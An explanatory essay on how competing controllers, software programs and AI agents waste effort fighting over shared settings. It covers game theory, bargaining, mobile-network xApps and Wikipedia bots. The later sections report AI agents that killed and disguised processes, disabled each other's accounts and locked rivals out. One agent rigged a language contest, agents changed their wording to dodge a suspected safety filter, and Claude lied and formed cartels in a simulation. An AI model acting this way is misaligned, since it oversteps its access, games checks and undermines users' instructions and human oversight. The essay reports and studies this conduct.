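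The first proposition is also limited to games that have an equilibrium. *The existence of Nash equilibria in n-player LQ-games* (Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella, 2008) shows that when all players share all their targets, an equilibrium exists only if their combined instruments don't outnumber the targets. If one player alone has enough instruments for every target, any instrument that a rival holds makes the total too large. The rival always has a reason to keep adjusting its instrument, so there is no equilibrium in which the stronger player wins. In the one-variable example, player 1 could win only because player 2 also cared about its own effort.

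They apply this condition to trade between countries, a problem the economist Robert Mundell described in 1968. One country's surplus is another's deficit, so all balances add up to zero. Three countries have three instruments but only two independent balances, since the third follows from the other two. In the simplest case, two countries each want a surplus of 10 with the other. The first country's balance is then a single variable with two reference values, 10 and −10. If one country stops using its instrument, the system has an equilibrium again, at the other country's goal.

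Di Bartolomeo and colleagues think history supports this, because trade policy was stable in the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States dominated, and chaotic in the 1930s, when no country did. The contrast fits the model but is weak evidence, because the 1930s had a depression, and governments had reasons to raise tariffs unrelated to the number of instruments.

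## Why a truce can fail when both sides would gain

Two controllers with gains of 100 and reference values of 10 and −10 hold their shared variable v at 0, each exerting an effort of 1,000. If both switched off, v would stay at 0, no further from either reference value. Simple machines carry on because their rules contain no way to stop. People, governments and software agents can stop, but often don't, even when they can see that a truce would benefit both sides.

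### What a standoff wastes

As in the policy games, an agent that minimises (v − r)² + c·u², where c is the weight on effort, acts as a proportional controller with a gain of 1/c. *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* similarly treats people and robots that interact physically as players in a game, each with a cost function for its own objectives.

Suppose the reference values are R and −R and nothing disturbs v. If both sides control, v is 0 and each effort is R/c. Each side pays R² for its error and c × (R/c)², or R²/c, for its effort:

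cost of mutual control = R²(1 + 1/c)

If both stand down, v is still 0 and each pays only R². The standoff therefore wastes R²/c on each side.

The waste grows as c, the weight of the penalty on effort, falls. When c halves, each side doubles its effort. Doubling the effort quadruples its square, and halving c halves the result, so each side's penalty doubles.

### To control or to stand down

A truce can fail because each side chooses only for itself. The game below is a worked model, not a published finding. Each side decides once whether to control, using the rule above, or to stand down and make no effort. If side 1 controls alone, it brings v to R/(1 + c), and its loss, in units of R², is c/(1 + c). Side 2 makes no effort but is further from its goal, so its loss is ((2 + c)/(1 + c))².

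| Cost to side 1, in units of R² | c = 2 (gain 0.5) | c = 0.1 (gain 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 controls, side 2 stands down | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Both stand down | 1 | 1 |
| Both control | 1.5 | 11 |
| Side 1 stands down, side 2 controls | 1.78 | 3.64 |

When c is 2, the two sides are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Side 1 has a smaller loss if it controls, whether side 2 stands down (0.67 rather than 1) or controls (1.5 rather than 1.78). The same is true for side 2. So both control and each has a loss of 1.5, although each would have a loss of only 1 if both stood down.

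When c is 0.1, the game is *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side does best by doing the opposite of what the other does, and both get their worst result when neither gives way. A side facing a controller has a loss of 11 if it fights, but only 3.64 if it stands down.

The game changes from one kind to the other when the costs in the last two rows are equal. Setting 1 + 1/c equal to ((2 + c)/(1 + c))² simplifies to c² + c = 1, so c is about 0.62 and the gain is about 1.62. Most working controllers have a higher gain than that. At a gain of 100, a side that stands down against a controller has a cost of 3.96, while one that fights has a cost of 101.

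A truce is unstable even when the penalty on effort is small. If side 2 stands down in the game of chicken, side 1 can cut its loss from 1 to 0.09 by controlling. The outcome is stable only when one side controls and the other gives way, and each side wants to be the one that controls.

Repetition can help a truce hold. Suppose two sides with c at 2 play repeatedly, and each stands down until the other controls, then controls in every later round. Cheating reduces a side's loss by 0.33 once and increases it by 0.5 in every later round, so the truce holds if the chance of another round is always at least 40%. In the game of chicken, the threat to fight forever is harder to believe, because carrying it out brings three times the loss of giving in. A more believable threat is to control until the cheat stands down.

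A truce in which both sides do nothing also leaves disturbances uncorrected. Suppose R is 10, c is 0.01 and a disturbance of 20 arrives. If neither side acts, v goes to 20 and their losses are 100 and 900. The second side will probably soon break the truce. If they had agreed to hold v at 0 together, their losses would be about 99 and 103, compared with about 9,900 and 10,300 in a fight. Agreeing on a reference value is therefore often better than agreeing to stop.

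### Easing off in steps

The two sides don't have to stop all at once. With R at 10 and c at 0.01, each side pays 100 + G² if both have a gain of G:

| Gain of both sides | Cost to each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 |
| 50 | 2,600 |
| 25 | 725 |
| 12.5 | 256 |

The first side to ease off runs little risk. If it halves its gain from 100 to 50 and the other side does nothing, v moves a third of the way towards the other side's goal, but the first side's cost still falls from 10,100 to about 4,600. Each of the three halvings in the table lowers a side's cost whether or not the other side halves its gain too, and together they remove more than 98% of the waste. Trust begins to matter at the next halving, because if one side goes from 12.5 to 6.25, the other does better by staying at 12.5.

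At high gains, the two sides are mostly making a mistake, because each one's rule treats the other's output as fixed. A controller can't discover the mistake from its own error. When it halves its gain from 100, its error rises from 10 to 13.3. Both sides' efforts also fall by a third, but its rule doesn't take that into account.

### Opponents who notice only a resistance

A controller can offer a truce only if it can detect the other controller. A thermostat represents temperature but not other thermostats. People can have much the same problem. The pilots at Nagoya could feel the control wheel resisting them, but had little chance of noticing what the autopilot was doing to the stabilizer.

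In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) studied people who affected each other's effort without knowing it. Two players sat side by side, each holding the handle of a robotic device. Each had to push a cursor forward to a target bar 15 cm wide, while the device resisted like a spring. They could touch the bar anywhere along its width, but the stiffness of each spring depended on both players' sideways positions.

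The spring stiffnesses followed the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to accuse the other, or "defect". Each serves 3 years if neither accuses the other and 7 years if both do. If only one does, that one goes free and the other serves 10 years. One end of the bar stood for cooperating and the other for defecting. A player who moved towards the defecting end got a softer spring and gave the other player a stiffer one. Each session had 20 sets of 40 trials, and Braun and colleagues changed which end was which after each set. Eight pairs took part, and eight people played alone with a handle in each hand.

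Everyone began each set at chance. By the end, all eight pairs had moved strongly towards mutual defection, the game's Nash equilibrium, while all eight people playing alone had moved towards cooperation. Nobody had explained the game to the players, who had been asked only to do the task as easily as possible.

The second game was closer to two controllers sharing a variable. The positions of the two handles added up to the position of an invisible mass, which the players had to bring to a target. Each player saw only how far the mass had moved in one direction, and the two directions were at right angles. If each player pulls only in the direction they can see, as in the Nash equilibrium, each stretches a spring by the full distance. If both pull along the diagonal, each stretches it by about 71% of that distance, which takes half the energy. Pairs again tended towards the Nash equilibrium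 and people with two handles towards the diagonal, although individual pairs and people varied a lot.

These results show that a wasteful pattern can develop without either party intending it, but they don't show why the pairs failed to cooperate. A person with two handles felt both springs and wanted both to be soft, while a player in a pair felt only one spring and had no reason to care about the other. The pairs therefore lacked both the information and the shared interest. Braun and colleagues suggest telling each player how much force the other feels and explaining how their own choices change that force. If pairs then cooperated, the missing information would have been the main obstacle. The researchers also point out that people cooperate almost half the time in ordinary prisoner's dilemma games, which offer two clear choices.

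In some theoretical work, cooperation is less stable when players can cooperate by degrees, because two players who each cooperate only slightly benefit little. The controllers with gains of 100 don't have this problem, since their first reductions save the most.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

Opponents who know about each other still have to agree on terms. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states led by rational people ever fight, when both sides would be better off agreeing to the same result without a war. In his example, two players must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better under any division that gives each more than $30.

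More generally, let p be the chance that side A wins a war, and let a and b be the losses that A and B suffer from fighting, whoever wins, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side likes gambling, both would rather settle than fight if A gets a share between p − a and p + b. This bargaining range always exists, but it narrows as the losses from fighting shrink. The two controllers, by contrast, gain more from a truce when they lose less per unit of effort. This is because they respond by making more effort, whereas the losses from fighting are fixed in Fearon's model.

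The range of divisions that both sides prefer to war can disappear if they disagree about who would win. If both players are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon doesn't regard this as a full explanation, because the two sides could compare what they know. He argues that they don't because each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it.

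He shows this with a model in which B can announce what it would fight for before A decides how much to take. If B loses nothing by making the announcement, it will say whatever leads A to take least, true or not. A knows this, so it ignores the announcement and takes as much as it would have anyway. To be believed, B has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would not want to do, such as mobilising troops, which can itself make war more likely.

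On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders gave such warnings little weight. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

In 1904, Japan looked weaker than it was. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. If the Russians had known how much the Japanese army had improved, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

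While a standoff holds the variable v at 0, neither controller can use v to determine whether the other is near its output limit or how long the other's battery will last. Each may therefore keep pushing because it estimates that the other will soon fail. Continuing until one fails would show which could last longer, but only after the losses that a truce would have prevented.

Private information also makes it worthwhile to appear stubborn. In the game of chicken with c at 0.1, side 2 will stand down if it is convinced that side 1 will control the variable no matter what. Side 1 then loses 0.09 instead of the 1 it would lose in a truce. A thermostat has this advantage automatically because nobody can persuade it to give way. A person has to convince others, and may do so by fighting when the fight itself isn't worth it. Fearon argues that a leader may choose a destructive war over a concession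 if the concession would make other states think the leader finds war too damaging. He similarly explains that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose because they want a reputation for being hard to subjugate. If both sides in the game of chicken hold out, each loses 11.

### Promises that one side would break

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fail to agree, because one of them would later have a reason to break the agreement. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repetition doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and couldn't retaliate in the next round.

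A truce between controllers is usually safer than the gunslingers' truce, because a controller can switch itself back on if the other starts pushing again. But it is just as fragile if whichever controller pushes first can disable the other.

Promises are also hard to believe when one side is getting stronger. In an example with illustrative numbers in Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a territory. A would have a 40% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance in any later year. The winner keeps the whole territory permanently. Each side loses as much from a war as it would gain from holding the whole territory for a year, and values each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's. If holding the whole territory for one year is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 10.

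If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A will be strong enough next year to demand 80% of the territory, leaving B with 20%, the least B would accept. Even if A gives B everything this year, B gets only 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so B attacks. Yet both would do better under a permanent split of 45% for A and 55% for B. A would get 4.5 instead of the 3 it can expect from a war, and B would get 5.5 instead of 5. The agreement fails because both know that A would demand more once it was stronger.

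A could solve this by giving up some of its future strength, if it had a way to. Fearon interprets the old practice of "compensation" between European powers in this way. A state that gained territory would let others gain some too, so that the balance between them didn't change much.

### Donations that cancel out

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a bargain between two colleagues who disagree about gun control. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports the bill. An onlooker points out that the two donations will cancel out, and that both of them also support Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty. Each would rather Oxfam got $2,000 than each campaign got $1,000, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam.

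The bargain also works when the two sides are unequal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 to match Rebecca's and still give $9,000 to his campaign. It can even work when each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then expects the two $1,000 campaign donations to have the same net effect as giving $500 to their own side. They should still agree if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as at their own campaign.

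Each person can check fairly easily here that the other has kept the bargain, by asking to see the receipt. They could also each put money into escrow and lose it if they cheated. If they make the same bargain every year, each can stop as soon as they see that the other has stopped, which gives both a reason to continue.

The shared variable, v, is a poor way for a controller to check whether the other side is keeping a truce, because v is 0 both in a truce and in a standoff. If R is 10, c is 2 and one side cheats, v moves by 3.3, but a disturbance of 3.3 would move it by the same amount. To verify a truce, a controller would have to measure the other's effort.

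Each side also has to trust that the other would have acted differently without the bargain, and Ord considers this kind of trust harder to establish. Christopher might have been planning to give $1,000 to Oxfam all along. By pretending otherwise, he could take $1,000 away from the gun-rights campaign without changing his own plans. Receipts can't show what someone would have done, and Ord thinks contract law can't help either. He expects bargains to work best over short periods and between people who know each other's character.

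Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to arrange such bargains between strangers. It would have matched donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats, sent the matched money to charities, and given the surplus to the party with more support. The site closed before it had arranged any trades, and Ord presumes that unresolved legal questions were the reason. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, and the commissioners had split 3–3. We therefore can't learn from Repledge whether enough people would have taken part.

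### Can language models agree?

Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose their actions, can recognise each other as parties and discuss terms. This removes one obstacle to a truce but leaves the others. Researchers can also easily run hundreds of negotiations between such agents, keeping the goals the same and varying one other condition at a time.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a common supply. Each agent had its own projects, which the other couldn't see. If their combined purchases would exceed the supply, both got nothing, as in the game of chicken when neither side gives way. In the games with the most conflict, the best possible joint reward was only half the sum of what each agent could earn if it got everything it wanted.

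| Conflict between the agents' goals | Share of best joint reward, no messages | Share with up to five messages each |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 63% |
| Moderate | 29% | 75% |
| None | 57% | 87% |

Talking helped a great deal, but the pairs still lost more than a third of the available reward when conflict was high. Each model could find the best allocation when it worked alone with full information, so poor reasoning about the task doesn't explain the loss. Some agents stuck with poor allocations even when they had nothing to gain by it. With fully compatible goals, pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents repeated a poor allocation in 31 of 51 cases where they could have improved on it. When Yao and colleagues wiped one agent's memory after every round, the pairs did this in 5 of 24 cases.

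*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep their agreements in a four-player game of conquest that only one player could win. Players could make private deals, but nothing in the game enforced them. The language-model agents kept 70.2% of their agreements and the human players 65.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Being able to negotiate raised the agents' win rate from 12.3% to 22.2%, and prompting them to deceive others where necessary raised it to 32.7%.

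*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with nine models departing from publicly announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. Shi and colleagues expect models to break their own promises too, but didn't test this. Many of the departures did no harm to the group. Models helped themselves in 73% of cases where they could do so without hurting the others, and in 38% of cases where it meant hurting them.

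*From Apology to Action* (2026) includes selected exchanges in which the models chose to make promises. In one, Gemini announced that it would cooperate in the next round, and both agents did. In another, Claude proposed that both cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Claude also once described mutual defection as cooperation. Two agents that use the same word for different actions can both intend to keep an agreement and still break it.

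*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of making cooperation worthwhile. The researchers told six models, released in 2024 and 2025, to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. When the models played once and could not make agreements, all except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then added different mechanisms to encourage cooperation and scored the average result from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

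| Mechanism | Average result |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners, with a record of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for both players | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on each player's action | 80% |

In theory, rational players can sustain full cooperation under each type of mechanism, so the differences come from how well the agents used them. Repetition did worse than contracts, although the 80% chance of another round was easily high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others, cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts.

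Contracts worked best in this comparison, and they also most directly address the problem of promises that one side would break. The agents wrote the contracts and voted on which one to use, but the game enforced them by making the payments automatically. Agents working for different owners would need someone to enforce their contracts.

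## Conflicts between software agents that share a system

Programs that share a computer system usually have no contract with each other, and many can't detect each other. Their conflicts tend to differ from a standoff between two controllers. In the two-controller model, the outputs add, so opposed outputs cancel and the shared variable stays still however large the outputs become. A software setting, such as a number in a configuration file, instead holds whatever value a program wrote last. If one program writes 10 and another then writes −10, the setting is −10.

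### Adding and overwriting

Suppose program 1's goal for the setting is 10 and program 2's is −10. Each program checks the setting once a second, half a second after the other, and rewrites it if the value is wrong. The setting then switches between 10 and −10 every half second. Its average is 0, the same as the stalemate value of two equally matched controllers, but the setting is never 0. Each program makes one change a second, and would make just as many if the goals were 10 and 9.9. The distance between the goals affects how far the setting swings, whereas in the two-controller model it determines how much effort each controller makes.

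A program can keep the setting at its own value for more of the time by checking more often, which has much the same effect as raising its gain. If program 1 checks ten times a second, it finds and replaces program 2's value after a twentieth of a second on average, so the setting is at 10 about 95% of the time. If program 2 speeds up to match, the setting is at each program's value half the time again, but both programs now make ten times as many changes as they did at first.

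A program that can change permissions can also win by barring the other program from writing, which takes only one action and works however often the other checks. When a goal takes a long time to reach, the conflict can prevent both sides from reaching theirs. If two agents each need an hour to rewrite a piece of software, and each deletes the other's unfinished version every half hour, neither will ever finish.

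### Control programs in mobile networks

The best measurements of overwriting come from mobile phone networks. The radio access network, or RAN, is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio, and Open RAN lets operators build it with equipment and software from different companies. An Open RAN network can run small control programs called *xApps*, which act on timescales from 10 milliseconds to a second, and *rApps*, which act more slowly. One company's xApp may be designed to maximize users' download speeds while another's is designed to save energy.

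The O-RAN ALLIANCE, which writes the specifications, sorts conflicts between these programs into three classes. In a *direct* conflict, two programs set the same parameter. In an *indirect* conflict, they set different parameters that affect each other or the same measure of performance. For example, one program may hand users over to a cell that another switches off to save energy. An *implicit* conflict is like an indirect one, except that operators can't observe the connection. Marken's cursor task would count as indirect, because moving the mouse in either direction changed both coordinates of the cursor.

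None of these definitions requires the programs to have incompatible goals. Two copies of one xApp would be classed as in direct conflict even though they have the same goal, so the classes show only where a conflict could arise. Whether one does arise can depend on circumstances. When hardly anyone is downloading, for example, a program meant to speed up downloads needs few resources and works well alongside one that saves energy.

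In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when the two goals clash. They used Colosseum, a wireless network emulator, to reproduce the radio conditions in part of Rome, with one base station and six user devices. The base station divided 50 blocks of spectrum among three groups of users: broadband customers, users who can't tolerate delay, and machines that send small messages. One program gave broadband a large share of the blocks to maximise throughput, the rate at which data reaches users. Another gave it only about 5 blocks to save energy.

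On its own, the throughput program delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second to the broadband users. When both programs ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput fell by about 50%, yet the network used more blocks than under the energy-saving program alone, so neither program achieved its purpose. Elsewhere the paper gives a 31.8% loss for what appears to be the same pair, without explaining the difference.

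These two programs were among five that each drew a new random allocation every 250 milliseconds from a bell curve around its own fixed average. None of them measured throughput or energy use, so they weren't controllers. The experiment therefore isolates overwriting, but escalation was impossible. A program that measured throughput might have responded to the shortfall by requesting even more blocks.

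In an eight-minute run, the researchers left the throughput program on and gave it a different partner every two minutes. The further apart the two programs' preferred allocations were, the more the allocation swung, as the simple model of overwriting predicts. Even a partner with a similar goal did some harm:

| Partner | Difference between the two programs' allocations (0 to 1) | Change in broadband blocks | Change in throughput |
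|---|---|---|---|
| Similar goal | 0.29 | −8.6% | −16.4% |
| Energy saving | 0.81 | −25.9% | −31.8% |

With each partner, throughput fell by a larger proportion than the number of blocks did. The swings may have caused some of the extra loss, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the effect of having fewer blocks. But with the similar partner, users who can't tolerate delay received 51% more blocks and had 84% less data waiting to reach them.

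The differences in the table come from running each program alone and comparing the allocations the two chose, so an operator can estimate how severe a conflict would be before it happens. Brach del Prever and colleagues first tried a standard statistic, the largest gap between the two programs' cumulative distributions. It reaches 1 as soon as the two ranges no longer overlap, however far apart they are. It was 0.98 for a moderately different partner and 1.00 for the energy-saving one, so it could show that two programs disagreed but hardly by how much. The statistic in the table uses the average gap instead, which gave 0.49 and 0.81 for the same two partners.

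The researchers also examined three programs that had learned by trial and error to respond to the state of the network. All three had the same goals, and the two that divided up the blocks performed very similarly, which suggests that they would conflict little. The programs with opposed goals sensed nothing, so the study doesn't cover opposed programs that both use feedback, where, based on the two-controller model, one would expect the most trouble.

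### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia keeps a record of every edit, so researchers can count how often one program undoes another's work. Volunteers run many *bots* there, programs that do repetitive jobs such as correcting links and removing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined all edits in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 for *reverts*, which restore an earlier version of a page. On the English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots 105 times each on average, compared with 3 times for human editors. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that the higher count doesn't mean bots fight more, because bots make far more edits than people do and a smaller share of their edits were reverts.

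The researchers kept a running score for each pair of editors to see how these exchanges developed. The score rose by one when the first editor reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. They sorted the pairs with more than five reverts by the shape of the score over time. Between two people, the score usually moved in one direction, because one person kept undoing the other's work. Between two bots, it more often went up and down. The bots' reverts came about a month apart and sometimes continued for years. The researchers called these exchanges "fights" and thought they probably arose because the people who ran the bots had no formal way to coordinate.

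Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study and rejected its main conclusion. Both had taken part in Wikipedia for more than ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it. This experience helped them interpret the records but may also have given them a stake in the site's reputation.

They collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. Half of the reverts in articles came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. The researchers then counted how often the same two bots had reverted each other on the same page:

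| What happened on the page | Share of reverts in articles |
|---|---|
| The second bot never responded | 93.9% |
| The second bot reverted once in return | 4.5% |
| The exchange went on longer | 1.48% |

Geiger and Halfaker also read the histories of individual pages, the discussions about them and the bots' applications for approval, because they couldn't tell from numbers alone what the bots were doing. Once they understood a type of revert, they searched the short notes that bots leave with their edits for other examples and checked a random sample by hand. Two kinds of link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles.

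One case involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which the earlier team had mentioned in the press as an example of conflict. Wikipedia's page "Japan-United States relations", spelt with a hyphen, only redirects readers to the article under its current title. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash, and Xqbot updated the redirect within five hours. Seven months later, a different editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the redirect's earlier text and so counted as a revert. But both bots were running the same code with the same goal, to make the redirect point to the article, and two people had moved the article. Either bot could have made both edits if the other had stopped running.

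A difference in method may also explain why the two studies disagree. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots over time and found them reverting each other back and forth, whereas Geiger and Halfaker counted exchanges within individual pages and found that bots seldom responded. Two bots that do the same maintenance on thousands of pages will sometimes undo each other's edits in both directions, even if neither ever returns to a page to restore its own version.

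The largest and best organised apparent attack came in March 2013, when Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia. These were hidden links between different language versions of an article, which had become redundant because a central database called Wikidata now stored them. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission in February and explained what the bot would do. The group that approves bots agreed within two days, and the bot finished the job without major objections. The removals happened after the period covered by the first study, but that study's method would have counted them as conflict. Tsvetkova and colleagues expected Wikidata to have ended most of the reverting they observed.

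Some Wikipedia bots did come into real conflict. In two cases, the same two bots reverted each other 41 times each on one article. But if Geiger and Halfaker are right about link maintenance, real conflicts must be mostly among the other 4.2% of article reverts, or about 24,000. Many of those reverts were routine too. For example, when an administrator temporarily locks a page, one bot adds a notice and another removes it when the lock ends. If administrators lock the page often, these edits can look like a long conflict.

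Even repeated reverting therefore does not prove conflict. Better evidence would be a bot restoring its own version after another bot has removed it, when nothing else has changed. By contrast, a bot that updates a link does so because someone has moved the article, and it needs to act again only if someone moves the article again.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

On Wikipedia, researchers had to infer what each program was for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the goals were known to conflict because the researchers had assigned them. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on one piece of server software written in Python. The researchers told each copy to convert the software to a different programming language, but didn't tell it that the others existed. They ran the experiment 120 times with each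 of several models and watched each run for four hours.

The agents soon found each other's changes. Whichever model they used, they quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage the others' work. They stopped each other's programs, wrote scripts to keep doing so automatically, disguised their own programs, and disabled each other's accounts. Much of their effort went into blocking the other agents' changes rather than the conversion. This makes sense when agents overwrite each other, because locking another agent out once can avoid any number of rewrites. In one run, an agent using Claude Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access to avoid "an infinite deploy war".

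Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when all the agents agreed to a truce. Others were never settled. Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs with a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or not at all. The agents that agreed to a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to intervene.

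Anthropic found that more capable models weren't always better at avoiding conflict. Agents using the Mythos models often locked the others out before looking for a constructive solution, though in some runs they later reversed the lockout and agreed on a truce. A more capable agent can overpower the others sooner, just as a controller with a higher gain can push harder.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem fair to the others but that Rust would probably win. The other two accepted the result and gave up their versions. This ended the conflict, but only because those two abandoned their users' instructions. In terms of the two-controller model, they changed their reference values without asking the people who set them.

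The experiment shows what these models can do when their instructions make it impossible for all of them to succeed. It can't show how often that happens elsewhere, and agents from different companies might behave differently from three copies of one model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes tests of the model, reports one similar case from the company's own use. Because of a fault, several agents solving mathematics problems were running in the same folder, sharing files and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of them stopped the others' processes and tried to protect their own, for example by disguising them or creating decoys.

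These agents' tasks were compatible, since each agent could have solved its own problems in a separate folder. The fault created a conflict over which processes would keep running. Some of the agents mistook the cause for a safety filter reacting to particular words in their reasoning, so they changed their vocabulary. Like the pilots at Nagoya, they could tell that something was opposing them but not what it was. Anthropic's automated monitoring, which covers most of its internal use of the model, found only this instance.

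### Undoing work towards a shared goal

Agents can also waste effort by overwriting each other when they all want the same result. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 agents worked on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. But when they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, every agent encountered the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

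Any one of the fixes would have satisfied all the agents, so they weren't in conflict. The problem was that they had run out of separate tasks. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with an existing compiler and the rest with the new one, so that the agents could find different bugs in different files.

Anthropic compared how well several models coordinate by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. An agent proposed a change by opening a *pull request*, which becomes part of the shared code only after someone merges it. With 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and Sonnet 4.6 opened 876, but few became part of the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Giving the agents specific roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

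Newer models merged most of their changes, but for different reasons. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, so they had little opportunity to clash. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also working extensively on shared files. Few clashes can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they hardly work together, much as many reverts on Wikipedia can mean conflict or routine maintenance.

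In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to submit jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they began sending requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This is rivalry rather than conflict in the strict sense, because the agents were competing for a scarce resource and not holding a setting at different values. Still, the waste grew in the same way as when two programs check a setting more and more often. Each agent had a reason to send more requests, but when they all did so, the requests interfered with one another.

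Agents may also share a general goal but differ over details that nobody specified. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports from the AI company Cognition that agents working in parallel make unstated choices about coding style and how to handle unusual cases. These choices often conflicted in earlier systems, and Yan thinks the problem remains for large groups of agents that write code at the same time. The problem resembles Powers's example of people who all want to help the poor but disagree about what that means. Yan's report draws on a developer's experience rather than measurement, but it fits the failed merges in Anthropic's test.

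Some work leaves less room for such differences. Anthropic describes a team of agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. The agents followed a shared plan that divided the proof into smaller theorems, and kept the theorem statements in separate files from the proofs. Once agents agree on a statement, they have little left to disagree about, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Two agents may still prove the same statement, but neither has a reason to replace the other's valid proof with its own.

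Teams of agents have also become much larger. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a prototype operating system. This shows that a very large team can finish a complicated product, but not how much of its work the agents undid. A researcher could measure that by counting the changes that one agent removed and another restored, and could then check whether the two had incompatible goals or had failed to notice each other.

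### Warnings about groups of agents

Some researchers see experiments like these as a sign of a wider danger. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may not be safe even if each is safe on its own. He cites a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which warned that agents acting together could gain dangerous abilities or goals that none of them has alone.

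The experiment with three programming languages supports part of this. Each agent had an ordinary instruction that it could have carried out alone without harming anyone, and the sabotage arose because the agents shared a system. But the experiment doesn't show a group acquiring a new goal, since the researchers had assigned all three goals. The stalemate between two controllers is another reason for some caution, because an observer could easily mistake the stalemate value for a goal of the group.

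Anderson also expects some kinds of training to make conflict more likely. Agents that learn to pursue their tasks too eagerly might turn small mistakes in their instructions into serious conflicts, and training agents to resist exploitation might make them less willing to give up a goal. There is some evidence that training matters. In a simulated business competition, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for dealing with hostile agents, and a model without this training didn't behave this way.

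That competition didn't test whether agents undo each other's work, so the link between such training and conflict over a shared system is still a conjecture. The three-language experiment gives some reason to doubt that newer models will necessarily fight more, because Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, while older models often didn't.

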